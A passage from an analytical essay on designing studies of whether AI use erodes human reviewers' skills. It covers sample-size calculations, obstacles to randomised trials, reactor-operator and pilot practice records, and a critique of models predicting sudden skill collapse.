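Real differences in skill between people considerably raise the number of people needed. If true skill has a standard deviation of 1, the study needs 189 people per group. Adjusting for scores on the first test reduces this to about 119, provided people otherwise keep their places relative to each other. But teammates tend to resemble one another, so eight people in one team provide less information than eight unconnected people. If a tenth of the remaining variation lies between teams of eight, each group needs about 200 people, or 25 teams.

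Testing whether maintained practice helps AI users more than it helps other engineers takes about four times as many people as detecting an AI effect of the same size. The full design would need around 1,600 engineers. Very few companies have that many doing similar work, so several companies would have to take part.

Fan, who wants to study students' everyday use of AI, recommends planning for even smaller effects, of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. Everyday use varies more than use in a trial, and errors in classifying it shrink the measured effect further. Detecting a difference of 0.2 takes about 390 people per group, and a difference of 0.1 takes about 1,570, before adjusting for participants being grouped in classes or teams. Fan drew on a pilot with 181 students, which was too small to compare different kinds of AI user.

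The tests also take a long time, almost 17 hours per person for 200 cases at five minutes each. Testing more people for less time is often better. With half as many cases each, and no adjustment for earlier scores, the study would need about 262 people per group instead of 189, but they would review about 30% fewer cases in total.

A longer study also needs fewer people, if the loss keeps growing. After four periods without practice, the reviewers in the example would have lost 1.18 instead of 0.37. Detecting that loss would take 19 people per group, even with real differences between people. A small study that runs for several years may therefore reveal more than a large one that ends after six months, unless many people drop out.

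The study should also be able to show that AI does little harm. If AI has no effect, the study would need only about 9% more people to show that any difference is smaller than 0.37.

### Obstacles

By December 2026, all the engineers at many software companies use AI, so those companies have no comparison group. Some organisations still ban AI for security reasons, and some professions are only starting to adopt it, but results from them may not apply elsewhere. A company that already uses AI can randomise who gets an upgrade, such as the move from an assistant that suggests lines of code to an agent that writes whole changes. This would measure the effect of the upgrade, but would miss any skill the engineers had already lost.

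Fan mentions another option, which is to encourage a random half of people to use AI and leave the rest alone. This needs far more participants. If the encouragement changes the behavior of only a quarter of the people who receive it, the difference between the groups shrinks to a quarter of what it would be if everyone responded, and the study needs 16 times as many people.

Employers may refuse to make teams wait for AI, because a company that expects it to multiply output will not want a third of its engineers to go without it for two years. It is much easier to randomly assign some people who already use AI to keep practising without it, since this takes at most a day a week. That study couldn't measure the total effect of AI on skill, but it could show whether more practice improves oversight, which an employer can act on. It is probably the most useful trial most companies could start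 now.

Baseline scores from before AI use are becoming harder to collect as more people adopt it. An employer that plans to introduce an AI tool next year can still test its reviewers this year, even if it has no study in mind. It should keep the test questions and each person's answers as well as the total scores, since later researchers will need them to check whether the questions have become outdated.

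The tools will also change during the study. Teams that start in the second year may get a much better AI than the first teams did, so a difference between the teams could come from the tool or from how long they have used it. Researchers could freeze the version, but they might then spend three years studying a tool nobody uses any more. It seems better to study the effect of having whatever tool is current, record the version behind every change, and keep the classes of planted error the same throughout.

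In medicine, withholding a useful tool could harm patients. A staggered rollout is easier to defend when a hospital can't install the tool everywhere at once, because somebody has to wait anyway. Doctors can also take their unaided tests on recorded examinations, so no patient goes without AI for the sake of a test. But a recording tests only whether a doctor notices a growth on the screen, not how carefully the doctor moves the camera, which affects what appears there.

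Finally, engineers may leave the study or hide their AI use, especially if they fear losing their jobs over a bad score. Fan proposes that a separate research group control the data and that nobody use the data for important decisions about individuals. Employers should adopt the same rule, but some will find it hard to ignore evidence that an engineer misses most security holes.

### What cohorts and siblings can add

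A trial inside companies can't detect changes that affect every team, such as universities dropping their courses on access control. To detect these, employers can test recruits in their first week and again after three years, and compare each year's recruits with earlier ones.

The trial makes such a cohort comparison easier to interpret. Suppose engineers with three years' experience catch 14 errors in one cohort and 11 in a later one, and the trial shows that three years of AI use at work reduces the number they catch by 1.5. The other half of the drop must come from something else, such as changes in education, recruitment or the test. Without the trial, researchers might attribute the whole drop to AI use at work.

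Comparing siblings could then help show whether a different mix of people explains the rest. A country that already tests most young men for military service could add a short task in which they look for mistakes in an AI-written argument, and researchers could compare brothers' scores. The task would measure general checking skills in 18-year-olds, so it would provide little evidence about professional reviewers. But it would cover people who later choose other careers, whom no employer tests.

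### Records from reactors and cockpits

The nuclear power industry already combines records of practice with repeated tests. US federal regulations (eCFR) require reactor operators to work a minimum number of shifts each quarter. Those who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision before they return to duty. All operators take an operating test every year and a written examination in each training programme, which lasts up to two years. Unless the regulator approves another programme, they also rehearse failures, which they can do on a simulator. They rehearse major failures, such as a loss of coolant or electrical power, every year, and others, such as a control rod in the wrong position, every two years.

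Researchers could use these records to study whether operators who work fewer shifts do worse on the next test, which would help estimate how quickly professionals lose the ability to diagnose a rare fault. Operators with few shifts may differ from the rest, for example because they have moved into management, so researchers should follow the same people over time. Operators also expect to face faults in the tests. To compute d′, researchers would need to add sessions in which nothing is wrong and count false alarms.

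Much of this information may disappear. Plants must keep an operator's answers and test results only until the licence is renewed, and a licence lasts six years. A plant that introduces AI in 2030 could have discarded many results from before 2026 by then. Researchers who want these results as a baseline should ask plants now to keep them.

The records for pilots are less informative. The eCFR's *Pilot qualification* lets pilots make their three required take-offs and landings in an approved simulator. A pilot who misses the minimum must make three more under supervision, including a take-off with a simulated engine failure. The rule doesn't specify how much of this flying must be done by hand, so the count is a poor measure of manual practice. It is an even poorer measure of practice at diagnosing faults, the skill that pilots seem to lose sooner.

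Gan and Gan suggest adapting the reactor rules to people who check AI output. Reviewers would have to do a minimum amount of unaided checking, take regular unaided tests, and work under supervision after falling below the minimum. The reactor rules are based on hours, whereas this minimum would depend on how many errors reviewers must be able to detect. An employer that adopted these rules would also collect most of the data the study needs.

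### Could skill collapse suddenly?

The calculations above assume that people lose a steady share of their skill. Some mathematical models predict a sudden collapse instead. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, describe human skill H, on a scale from 0 to 1, with the equation

rate of change of H = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

where D is the share of work that people delegate to AI. The first term is learning, which comes only from the work people still do themselves. The second is forgetting. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are, so losing skill leads to more delegation, which leads to further loss. In the simulations, people keep more than 80% of full skill while AI stays below 80% of expert level, but only 16% when AI reaches 90%. The drop is steepest at about 85%.

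Park and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence supports their rates of forgetting but not the existence of a threshold. The rates are also doubtful, because they attribute the whole fall in the Polish colonoscopy study to lost skill and estimate a loss of 2% a week. At that rate, doctors would keep less than 5% of their skill after three years, yet the doctors whom Okumura and colleagues followed for three years showed no decline. By the paper's measure, AI passed the threshold in March 2023, when GPT-4 reached 86% of expert level on a set of professional and academic tests.

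The prediction that people could hardly ever regain a lost skill also depends on the assumption that ε is only 0.01. At that value, a complete beginner in the model learns about 25 times more slowly than someone who is half trained, so recovery from a very low level is extremely slow. But real companies train complete beginners within a few years.

In another simulation, *Deskilling Traps*, the sudden change comes from defining a worker as trapped if both skill and awareness of one's own limits end up below 0.3. The share of novices who are trapped jumps from zero to at least 90% when the AI's reliability passes about 0.938. But novices' average skill falls only from 0.053 when the AI is right half the time to 0.047 when it is right 99% of the time. Skill is far below 0.3 throughout, so the jump must occur because awareness falls below the cut-off.

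In *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) get decline, improvement or a 31.5-year cycle from the same equations, depending on the values they choose for AI's effects. They do not fit those values to data, and they know of no record that follows people's abilities through several years of AI use.

The models also differ on how much practice would help. If people do a fifth of their work without AI, their final skill rises from 0.16 to 0.31 in the model by Park and colleagues, and from 0.05 to 0.13 in *Deskilling Traps*. A trial could test this by assigning some teams half a day of practice a week and others one or two days.

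To find out whether a decline speeds up, researchers need at least three tests after people start using AI, and preferably more. They should also have some teams return to unaided work, to test the prediction from Park and colleagues' model that people who have lost most of their skill will barely recover. In theory, people might also take longer to recover from small setbacks as a collapse approaches. Jolakoski and colleagues say their model is too simple for this slowing to serve as a practical warning sign. The slowing would also be hard to detect with scores as noisy as those from a 200-case test.

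An employer can't wait for these results before deciding how often to test. Even if skill declines at a steady rate, testing less often requires a larger reserve. The reserve of 1.372 is enough only if the employer knows its reviewers' skill at the moment the checker fails. Reviewers last tested one period earlier need to have scored 1/0.9⁴, or 1.52, and those last tested four periods earlier need to have scored 1/0.9⁷, or 2.09. If a period is three months, testing once a year instead of every quarter therefore requires a reserve more than a third larger.

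If decline can accelerate, even that reserve may be too small, and the company should test more often as scores approach the minimum. If it tests a different random quarter of its reviewers every three months, it gets a new estimate of the group's average each time, while each person still takes only one test a year.
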